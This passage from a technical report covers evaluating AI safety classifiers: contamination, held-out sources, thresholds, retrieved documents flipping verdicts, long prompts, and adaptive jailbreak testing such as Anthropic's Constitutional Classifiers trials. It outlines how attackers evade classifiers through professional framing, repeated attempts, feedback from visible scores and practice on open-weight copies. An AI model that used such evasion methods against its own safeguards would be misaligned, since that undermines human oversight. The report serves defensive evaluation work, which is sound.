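If the harm is 19 times as bad as the delay, the system should hold any request with a probability of harm above 5%, which includes almost every doubtful case. The company should count held harmless requests as over-blocking, even if a reviewer later approves them, because holding a request until tomorrow effectively blocks it for someone waiting for an answer.

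When the classifier is unsure about a request, the system can often get more context without involving anyone. It can have the assistant write a reply, hide that reply from the user, and have the classifier judge the request and reply together. The reply to "How much is a fatal dose?" might be a warning and a helpline number, which the system could show whatever the user's reason for asking.

A clarifying question works best when the user can supply a missing fact, such as what "that one" refers to. It works less well for finding out why someone wants something, because a person with a harmful purpose can claim a harmless one. A classifier that has learned to treat phrases like "for a history class" as signs of harmless intent would then accept the answer. Reddy and colleagues point out that when a model declines because of a specific gap in the evidence, the user can fill it, for example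 with a better photograph. In text, "Which file do you mean?" likewise shows the user what to supply, unlike "I can't assess this request."

Finally, a classifier can achieve a low selective risk by abstaining on everything difficult. Suppose a test has 800 easy requests, 100 that are difficult but clear to a careful reader, and 100 that are truly ambiguous. Classifier A gets the easy ones right and refers the other 200, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is zero. Classifier B gets the easy ones right, refers only the ambiguous ones, and makes 10 mistakes on the difficult but clear ones, so its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 1.1%. A has the lower selective risk, but B correctly handles 90 requests that A refers.

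To detect whether a classifier abstains because of a keyword rather than missing context, a tester has to measure abstention separately on ambiguous requests and on clear but difficult ones. XSTest is a convenient source of clear but difficult requests, provided that the classifier wasn't trained on it. A classifier that abstains on the question about killing a Python process, which needs no further context, still depends on the word "kill".

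## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

XSTest, like any benchmark, shows little about a classifier that trained on it. The usual precaution is to train on a random selection of a dataset's rows and test on the rest. The classifier then hasn't trained on the exact test questions, but it has trained on others by the same writers, in the same format and on the same subjects, whereas a company's users will probably write differently.

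A stricter procedure has five steps:

1. List every source of the training data, including texts that a language model imitated when writing examples.
2. Remove test items that also appear in the training data, along with near-copies and translations.
3. Keep whole sources and whole topics out of training.
4. Fix the decision threshold before looking at any test result.
5. Report the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately for each source.

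### Holding out whole sources

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a classifier's test results depend on whether random rows or whole sources are held out for testing. The study combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. Some datasets contain harmful requests or attempts to hijack an assistant, and others contain ordinary instructions and e-mails. Fomin trained a simple classifier to separate malicious from harmless texts using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In tests on random rows, its AUROC was 0.996, which means a malicious text scored below a harmless one in about 1 comparison in 250.

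Fomin then held out one whole dataset at a time, as Faulkner and colleagues did with their checking models. AUROC fell to 0.912, or about 1 wrong comparison in 11. With activations from three other models, it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test portions, which allow a closer comparison:

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the same source | Accuracy with the whole source held out |
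|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron e-mails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The large ones probably arise because a classifier can learn to recognise which dataset a text came from, as the detectors tested by Wang and colleagues seem to have done. Most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing a text's source is enough to label it. A second classifier, trained on the same activations to identify the source, was right 89% of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both kinds of text, so single-label datasets aren't the whole explanation.

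The drop in AUROC may overstate the problem a little, because Fomin pooled scores from a separate classifier for each held-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The classifiers were also much simpler than a fine-tuned Llama Guard, whose AUROC could fall by more or less.

Holding out one source isn't enough if a similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The classifier caught 71% of their requests when one was held out at a time, and 45% when both were held out. This is why the procedure holds out topics as well as sources. Different sources can also contain the same texts. Fomin found that about 10.5% of texts were exact duplicates across datasets, although all of the duplicates were harmless.

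Holding out each dataset in turn requires one training run per dataset, which takes minutes for a simple classifier but could take a lot of computation for a large one. A developer can instead permanently reserve two or three datasets for testing. Better training probably won't remove the need for this test. Fomin tried seven standard methods for reducing a classifier's dependence on the source of its data, and they changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

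### Fixing the threshold

At a threshold of 0.5, Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in one held-out dataset and 17.4% of the Enron e-mails. A tester could hide this difference by picking a new threshold for each dataset, but a company has to choose a single threshold in advance, just as it has to choose between Qwen3Guard's two modes.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold can improve a score. Their detector of attacks on language models has an F1 of 0.77 on 50 test prompts at a threshold of 0.5, and 0.92 at 0.65. On 200 prompts from another benchmark, JBB-Behaviors, they report an F1 of 0.714 in what they call a blind evaluation. But according to a note to their results, this is the best F1 over all thresholds on that benchmark, reached at 0.80, so they used the test answers to choose the threshold. Half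 the prompts in the benchmark are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667.

*Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own detector, follows a better order. The developer chose one threshold for all 16 benchmarks, using predictions from copies of the detector that hadn't trained on the texts being scored, and capped the false-positive rate at 1%. Those copies may still have trained on other texts from the same sources. *Gate AI* also describes a problem that the five steps can't fully solve. The general language model underneath a classifier may have been trained on the benchmarks before it was adapted into a classifier. Outsiders usually can't check this, so the safest test texts are those written after that original training ended.

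### Harmless documents around a request

The text around a familiar request can make the classifier's input unlike its training data. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. If the classifier processes the combined text, the documents may change its output even though the request is the same.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, comparing their verdicts on each request with and without five relevant Wikipedia passages added. The classifiers were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which received the same moderation instructions.

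Adding the passages changed an average of 10.9% of each classifier's verdicts on requests, with a range of 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of these changes replaced a correct "unsafe" with a wrong "safe". Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", which implies about 19 more misses per 100 harmful requests.

The researchers also tested 54,179 replies from eight language models. They added the passages only to the request shown with each reply and left the reply unchanged. Between 5% and 15% of verdicts flipped, with an average of 8.4%. The researchers read 150 of these cases and judged that the verdict had changed from right to wrong in 64% of them. The share was 80% for Llama Guard 4 and 33% for Llama Guard 3, based on 30 cases each.

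For 1,569 harmless requests that sound alarming, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were mistakes. She and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia text pushes classifiers towards "safe", which would explain why it hides some harmful requests and clears some harmless ones, much as a laxer threshold would. They report verdicts rather than scores, so it isn't clear whether the text also made the classifiers worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

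A single passage caused most of the verdict flips, and using ten added few more. Passages on random subjects also changed verdicts, less often than relevant ones for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models but more often for Llama Guard 4. A different search method lowered the flip rates but did not eliminate the flips.

The passages may not cause all of the flips. The combined text also includes an instruction to answer the question using the documents, and She and colleagues don't report testing that instruction without documents. They don't report a placebo either, which matters because gpt-oss-120b was very unstable in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's placebo test.

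Neither of the two mitigations tested helped much. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on replies. The smaller gpt-oss model often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate for three of the five classifiers on requests and for all five on replies. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on requests went from right to wrong.

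A simpler precaution for requests is to classify the user's message before adding any documents. The documents may also contain harmful material, so they would need a separate check.

### Unfamiliar subjects

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 classifiers across eight fields, including finance, law and education. (Their benchmark is unrelated to PolyGuard, the multilingual classifier that HaloGuard's developers used for comparison.) They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents, such as codes of conduct and government regulations. Language models with few safety restrictions wrote texts that break each rule, and the researchers then had each text rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic. These are some of the F1 scores:

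| Classifier | Messaging | GDPR | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 61.2 | 32.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.7 | 7.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
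| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

The "GDPR" column covers the European Union's data-protection law. If each field has equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, as the pairing implies, a classifier that flagged every text would score 66.7. Only four of the 19 classifiers scored higher than that on law, and none did on code.

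A classifier's rank in one field is a poor predictor of its score in another. Llama Guard 3 is close to the best on cybersecurity, but on code it caught only 7.5% of the harmful texts. Some of these failures come from policy rather than unfamiliar wording, because a classifier whose rules don't cover data protection will miss GDPR violations even if it interprets the text correctly. A company that needs those rules enforced has the same problem whether policy or wording causes the misses.

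Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions in a series cover more kinds of risk but can do worse on common ones. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, F1 rose on messaging and fell in the other six fields. The drop is only partly a loss of skill. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal texts, but its F1 was lower than it would have been had it flagged everything, so it must have flagged most of the harmless ones too. Still, a company that replaces a classifier with its successor should repeat all its tests.

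### Long texts

Length alone can make an input unfamiliar to a classifier. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied kNNGuard, a classifier that needs no training. It stores a language model's activations for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example texts, then scores a new text using the 13 most similar examples, giving closer ones more weight. It normally combines this score with a second one based on sentence embeddings.

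The usual examples are at most 256 tokens long. These are the AUROCs of the activation part alone on prompts from Aegis 2.0:

| Language model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |

On the longest prompts, the activation part was hardly better than chance. The combined score fell less, from 0.810 to 0.755 with Qwen, because the embedding part uses only the first 256 tokens of each text. The harmful subject usually ran through the whole prompt, so those tokens were enough to detect it. The embedding part would miss a harmful sentence near the end of a long, innocent document.

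Much of the drop came from comparing long prompts with short examples. Ronchetti added a second set of 100 examples, all longer than 256 tokens, and used it for long prompts. The activation part's AUROC on the longest prompts, averaged over the two models, rose from 0.554 to 0.722. Scoring each prompt at several points, instead of only at its end, raised it to 0.828.

The gain may be slightly inflated, because some of the long test prompts come from the same portion of Aegis 2.0 as the long examples. Ronchetti removed exact matches and prompts with the same first 200 characters, but prompts built on the same template could remain if they start differently. A verdict-token classifier doesn't compare texts with stored examples, so it may respond to length differently. Its developer can still run the same check by reporting results separately for short, medium and long texts.

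### What overlap can explain

When a classifier does well on a benchmark that shares texts with its training data, the overlap may not be the reason. Suppose a share *o* of the harmful test texts also appears in the training data, and the classifier catches a share *r* of all the harmful test texts. Even if it caught every text it had already seen, its recall on the others would be at least

(*r* − *o*) / (1 − *o*).

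In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report enough data to estimate their small Russian and English classifier's minimum recall on prompts absent from its training data. At least 27.1% of their Russian prompt-injection test also appears in the training data. The classifier missed only 4 of the test's 4,417 attacks, so its recall on the unshared attacks was at least 99.8%, if the overlap check found every shared prompt. On Aegis 2.0, where the overlap was 21.3%, it caught 79.4% of harmful prompts. If the overlap was equally common among harmful and harmless prompts, recall on the unshared harmful ones was at least 73.8%, so memorised prompts could have added at most about 6 percentage points.

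These limits apply only to copies that the developers could find. Their search only compared texts in the same language, so it would miss a Russian training text whose English translation was in a test. The remaining test texts may also share a source or style with the training data, which removing duplicates can't fix.

The developers had also reserved a test set before development and used it only once, after the classifier was final. It contained 71 harmless replies, most of them from role-play conversations meant to get past an assistant's safeguards. The classifier wrongly flagged 40 of them, or 56%. Its false-positive rates were 4% and 19% on the two sets that the developers had consulted during development. Oblakov and colleagues think the replies' unusual style is a likely cause. Removing duplicates from the other two sets wouldn't have revealed the problem, because neither resembled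 the reserved set.

A detector can also do poorly on a new benchmark for reasons other than memorisation. Neves and colleagues report that protectai-v2, another company's detector, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts, which partly overlap with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They describe this as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

However, the two tests measure performance on different tasks. The 50 prompts include prompt injections, whereas JBB-Behaviors contains plain requests for harmful content, along with harmless counterparts. Protect AI warns in its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* that this prompt-injection detector doesn't detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around an assistant's safety training. Fomin also tested this detector, which caught none of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench but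 caught all the attempts to extract a hidden password and, despite the warning, 74% of the jailbreaks.

The fall to zero is therefore expected of a detector that ignores harmful requests. Memorisation may have helped it on the 50 prompts, but this comparison can't show that. Neves and colleagues present the zero as the detector's best F1 over all thresholds, but it must come from a fixed threshold, because a threshold that flags every prompt would give 0.667.

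### A test plan for one classifier

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the training portions of WildGuard and Aegis 2.0, plus some machine-written banking examples, to screen requests to a bank's assistant. The bank decides in advance that the classifier may miss at most 15% of the harmful requests from any source and block at most 1% of its customers' harmless requests. Other companies would choose different limits, but they should write them down before testing.

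| Test set | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, with none of it used in training | 400 | 400 |
| Fraud, tested on a copy trained without any fraud examples | 400 | 400 |
| Requests longer than 1,000 tokens, from unused sources | 400 | 400 |
| New requests written by bank staff, with and without retrieved documents | 400 | 400 |
| A random sample of the bank's own traffic | As many as occur | 2,000 |

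To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *w*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

cases. For a miss rate near 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is 384, which the table rounds up to 400. The cases have to be independent. Four hundred rewordings of 20 requests contain little more information about new requests than the original 20.

With 400 harmful requests, 40 misses give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. The classifier passes if the whole interval is below the 15% limit, which means 46 misses or fewer, and fails if the whole interval is above it, which means 74 or more. If the number of misses is between these, more requests need to be tested. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when errors are rare.

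The limit on false alarms is much lower, so the bank needs more harmless requests. In the sample of 2,000, a classifier would pass with up to 11 false alarms and fail with 29 or more. At its average false-positive rate of 4.3%, HaloGuard would produce about 86. The 400 harmless requests in each of the other sets give only a rough estimate, but they would reveal a problem as large as the one with the Enron e-mails.

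The traffic sample contains too few harmful requests to measure the miss rate precisely. If 1% of requests are harmful, a sample with 2,000 harmless requests will include only about 20 harmful ones. If the classifier missed two of those, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 3% to 30%. The requests written by staff provide more harmful examples. People should label all the new requests without seeing the classifier's decisions.

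The bank should not deploy the classifier if it fails on ToxicChat, on long requests, on the staff's requests without documents or on the bank's traffic, even if the average over all the sets looks good. If the classifier fails only when documents surround the request, the bank can run it before the document search and test it again. A failure on fraud comes from a copy of the classifier that the bank won't use, but it shows that the deployed classifier may miss new kinds of harm that are absent from its training data. In that case, the bank should have people review requests on new subjects until the developer has added examples of them.

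Rejecting a bad classifier takes far fewer test cases than approving a good one. The 71 harmless replies in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's reserved set give a wide interval for its false-positive rate, from 45% to 67%, but that is enough to reject it because no bank would accept even 45%. If a classifier passed every test in the table, the bank would still have no estimate of its error rate on requests deliberately reframed to get past it.

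## Testing against deliberate rephrasing

The bank's test sets contain only requests written before testing began. If the system blocks a request, someone who wants a harmful answer can reword it, try again, and keep whichever version passes. The test requests aren't changed in response to the classifier's verdicts, so its score on them overstates how well it will hold up against someone who can see those verdicts.

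The chance that someone gets a rephrased request past a classifier depends on what feedback they see as well as how often they try. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, but someone who could feel each dial click into place would need at most 40 tries. Similarly, a visible score that drops after a small change can show that the change helped, while a plain "blocked" message reveals little.

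A fixed test runs the same list of texts through every classifier, so it is easy to run and repeat. In an adaptive test, people or language models try to get past one classifier, revising their requests based on its output. Some developers continue adaptive testing after release because they keep retraining the classifier and people keep finding new ways past it.

Repeating a harmful request without rewording it can defeat a chat assistant. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers had a model answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times at its default settings. By their manual count, about 42% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Most verdict-token classifiers are less exposed to this because the same text gets practically the same score each time. LLaDA-Guard hides tokens at random, so resubmitting a borderline request could get it through unless the developer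 fixes which tokens are hidden for each text.

An adaptive test may adapt to only part of a system. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence whose first stage compares each prompt with a store of known attacks. A language model reworded 1,440 attack prompts for up to 20 rounds each, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of these, 232 (16.1%) passed the first stage, 48 (3.3%) also passed the next, and 20 (1.4%) led to a harmful answer. The original prompts succeeded more often (4.9%). This is good evidence for having several layers, but little evidence of how well they would stop a determined person, who would react to the whole system's response and wouldn't stop after getting past one filter.

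### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts gave a harmful request a professional framing. Each classifier received each prompt once, and nobody revised a prompt after seeing a verdict.

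Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drops were 6.5 points for Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion parameters) and 9.9 points for the smaller Llama Guard 3. Young suggests that these two may be better choices where people expect new attacks. But they gave wrong or unusable answers on 34.3% and 35.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 8.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B.

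Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A classifier that called everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of over 30 points with no change in behaviour. The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each classifier caught. The estimates below are ranges because each classifier's results on the 10 harmless new prompts are unknown.

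| Classifier | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 35.9% |
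| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |

The larger Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop disappears. Qwen3Guard's detection rate did fall, from about nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three.

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Qwen3Guard got 49 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 42%, so chance can't explain its fall in accuracy. Differences of a few points between classifiers, such as the smaller ShieldGemma at 27.6% and Nvidia's Nemotron at 24.1%, could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because 75 of the new prompts use only two kinds of framing and so are not independent. In one of those groups, the best classifier caught 7 of 28 prompts, for an interval of 13% to 43%.

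Young says the gap may come from training-data contamination or from a difference in the kind of prompt. The new prompts were unfamiliar, and their purpose was harder to recognise because their author wrote them in styles expected to succeed. To separate the two causes, a tester could write both the new and the public requests in two versions, one plain and one with a professional framing. Misses on the plain new requests would point to unfamiliarity, and misses on the framed public requests would point to the framing.

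The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but some labels depend on policy, as in the benchmarks that HaloGuard's developers reviewed. The published examples include questions about household safety and pleas for an exception to a shop's returns policy.

How a system handles unclear answers also affects how many harmful prompts it stops. Granite Guardian 3.2 correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts, but Young reports that it explicitly allowed only 12.5%. The rest presumably got no usable verdict, and in 11.1% of its responses the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A system that blocked every prompt the model didn't clearly label "safe" would have stopped about 87% of the harmful prompts, along with about 34% of the harmless ones.

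### Thousands of hours of human testing

The most extensive published human testing was on classifiers from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier for requests and another that scores replies as the assistant writes them. Both cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The developers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training used this list to write harmful and harmless requests and replies. The developers then varied these texts by paraphrasing, translating and otherwise changing their form. They also used automated red-teaming, in which a model receives descriptions of known attacks and writes new attacks to add to the training data. Ordinary harmless texts helped limit over-blocking.

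Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to the human trial, and about 183 took an active part. The testers knew how the system was built and tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a subject. For most of the trial, they could submit a report, learn which of their answers had passed, and try again. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

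None of the 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five. Partial success was still fairly common. More than 30 reports had a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four had one to the hardest. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that the classifiers resist universal jailbreaks than that they catch every harmful request.

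Many of the best-scoring reports succeeded by changing the question, sometimes into a mostly harmless one. Some very long answers also gained points from the automatic grader without being very useful. In a sample of the testers' prompts, even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The defences should get credit only for the fall from 16% to 0.5%, since the other 84% of prompts failed even without them.

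The prototype tested in the human trial refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version, which was not part of that trial, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation than running the assistant alone. It covered only chemical weapons, and automated attempts to get past it succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% without the classifiers. A version that applied the improved training to the prototype's broader subject refused about 1.74% of traffic.

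People attacked a demonstration version in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with it in eight days. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's earlier trial had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing.

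### The 2026 successor

The first classifiers judged requests and replies separately, and further testing found attacks that exploited this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. Earlier tests showed that a harmful request can make a classifier wrongly flag a refusal. Hiding the request from the classifier isn't a complete solution, because the request may be the only clue to what a disguised reply means.

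The final system has two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combines the two scores. It uses about 3.5% as much computation as the first design, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the assistant.

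Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
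| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's rate is 3.7 times lower than the first design's, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If the two were equally easy to break, testers would still find at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities in the final system about 15% of the time. The rewards, half of the questions and the assistant behind the classifiers also changed. Testers of the last two designs received sample questions and grading guides, which should have made their work easier, so that difference strengthens the case for the new system.

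The size of the cut in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but in the comparison above, the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop is closer to a third. These low rates apply only to classifiers for one narrow group of subjects, while a general moderation classifier has to distinguish harmful from harmless requests about fraud, self-harm, hacking and much else.

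Testers in a paid programme can also miss jailbreaks that better-equipped people find. No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe. Experts outside the programme did, though Cunningham and colleagues say it took substantial effort and automated tools. Testers have found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours, but that result also depends on who the testers were.

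Rephrasing a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A test that measures only whether an attack gets past the classifier would count both as complete successes. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

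In May 2025, Anthropic moved its testers to the classifiers on the newly released Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

### HaloGuard's weekly cycle

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a more regular process for Astroware's open classifier, HaloGuard, which runs in seven-day cycles. For the first four days, participants can submit attacks on an assistant that HaloGuard protects. Over the next three, the developers select the successful attacks and retrain HaloGuard on them. The updated classifier is then tested in the next cycle.

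Some attacks are meant to elicit harmful content, and others to make the assistant reveal secrets. For harmful content, language-model judges give full, partial or no credit. For secrets, the developers plant known values in the system and check for exact matches, so an attacker can't get credit for a convincing but made-up secret. Rewards depend on the quality and novelty of the attack, and a filter removes submissions that are too similar to others.

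The report gives no results from these cycles. It doesn't include the number of participants or attempts, the success rate, or a comparison of HaloGuard before and after a round of retraining. Its abstract says the protocol continuously hardens the classifier, but its conclusion leaves a "hardening curve", a record of improvement over successive versions, to future work.

The scoring would also make HaloGuard's contribution hard to measure. If the classifier lets a harmful request through and the assistant refuses it, the attack is scored as a failure even though the classifier made a mistake. The developers would need to record HaloGuard's verdicts separately. The similarity filter helps collect varied training data, but it could hide how many slight rewordings of one successful attack also work.

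A falling success rate from week to week wouldn't prove that HaloGuard had improved, because the best testers might have lost interest. A fairer comparison would give the same testers an old and a new version in random order, without saying which was which. The developers would also have to measure false positives after each round, since retraining on successful attacks can make a classifier flag more harmless requests.

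### What a credible result reports

A result should state how many attempts each request received. For a set of harmful requests, the success rate after *k* attempts is

S(*k*) = (requests with a harmful rewording that passes within *k* attempts) / (all requests).

The classifier's recall under attack is 1 − S(*k*). Reporting it at 1, 10 and 100 attempts shows how quickly the defence weakens. Even S(100) is only a lower bound on the success rate of a more patient person. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own automated search. The Constitutional Classifiers comparison divides successes by the total number of attempts. This gives a success rate per attempt, which doesn't measure recall under attack because a person needs only one success and can then reuse it.

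Testers should also report what they could see: only whether the assistant answered, the classifier's verdict, its score, or its weights. Sharma's testers knew the system's structure but attacked it through Anthropic's service. Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard are available to download, so anyone can practise on a private copy, see every score and make unlimited attempts. Testers of open classifiers should assume that attackers have this access.

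People then have to check that the rewording kept the original meaning and harm. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* has a judge model score each answer against the original request, so an attack can't score well by asking for something easier. When a rewording passes the classifier but is no longer harmful, testers should keep trying others. Otherwise they will count the request as safe when the next attempt might have succeeded.

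Recall should also be reported at a threshold that gives a fixed, low false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their later version to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false positives within set limits, including an increase of at most 0.5 points on one collection of user conversations.

Suppose testers try up to 50 rewordings of each of 200 harmful requests against a classifier that blocks 1% of harmless requests. For 90 of the harmful requests, at least one rewording gets through, but readers find that for 20 of those 90, none of the rewordings that got through are still harmful. That leaves 70 successes, so S(50), the success rate within 50 attempts, is 35%. Recall is therefore 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 71%. The same classifier might catch 95% of a fixed list of paraphrases.

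### Which training methods have faced such tests

The training method behind Constitutional Classifiers has been tested the most against deliberate rephrasing. Its data include harmless texts near the boundary and reworded harmful texts, so it overlaps with training on paired data and on paraphrases. The human trials can't show how much either kind of text contributed. In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. This is some evidence that training on varied wording helps, although the variations went well beyond paraphrase.

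There is a protocol for adaptively testing HaloGuard's strict pairing of harmful and harmless requests, but no published results. Lek and colleagues haven't reported an adaptive test of masked-token reconstruction. Pinneri and Louizos tested paraphrase consistency only on rewordings prepared in advance, and Feng and colleagues tested component suppression with a small set of added refusals. Laidlaw and Feizi tested abstention, which lets a classifier decline to give a verdict, on photographs altered to fool the classifier. No comparable result exists for text classifiers that can abstain.
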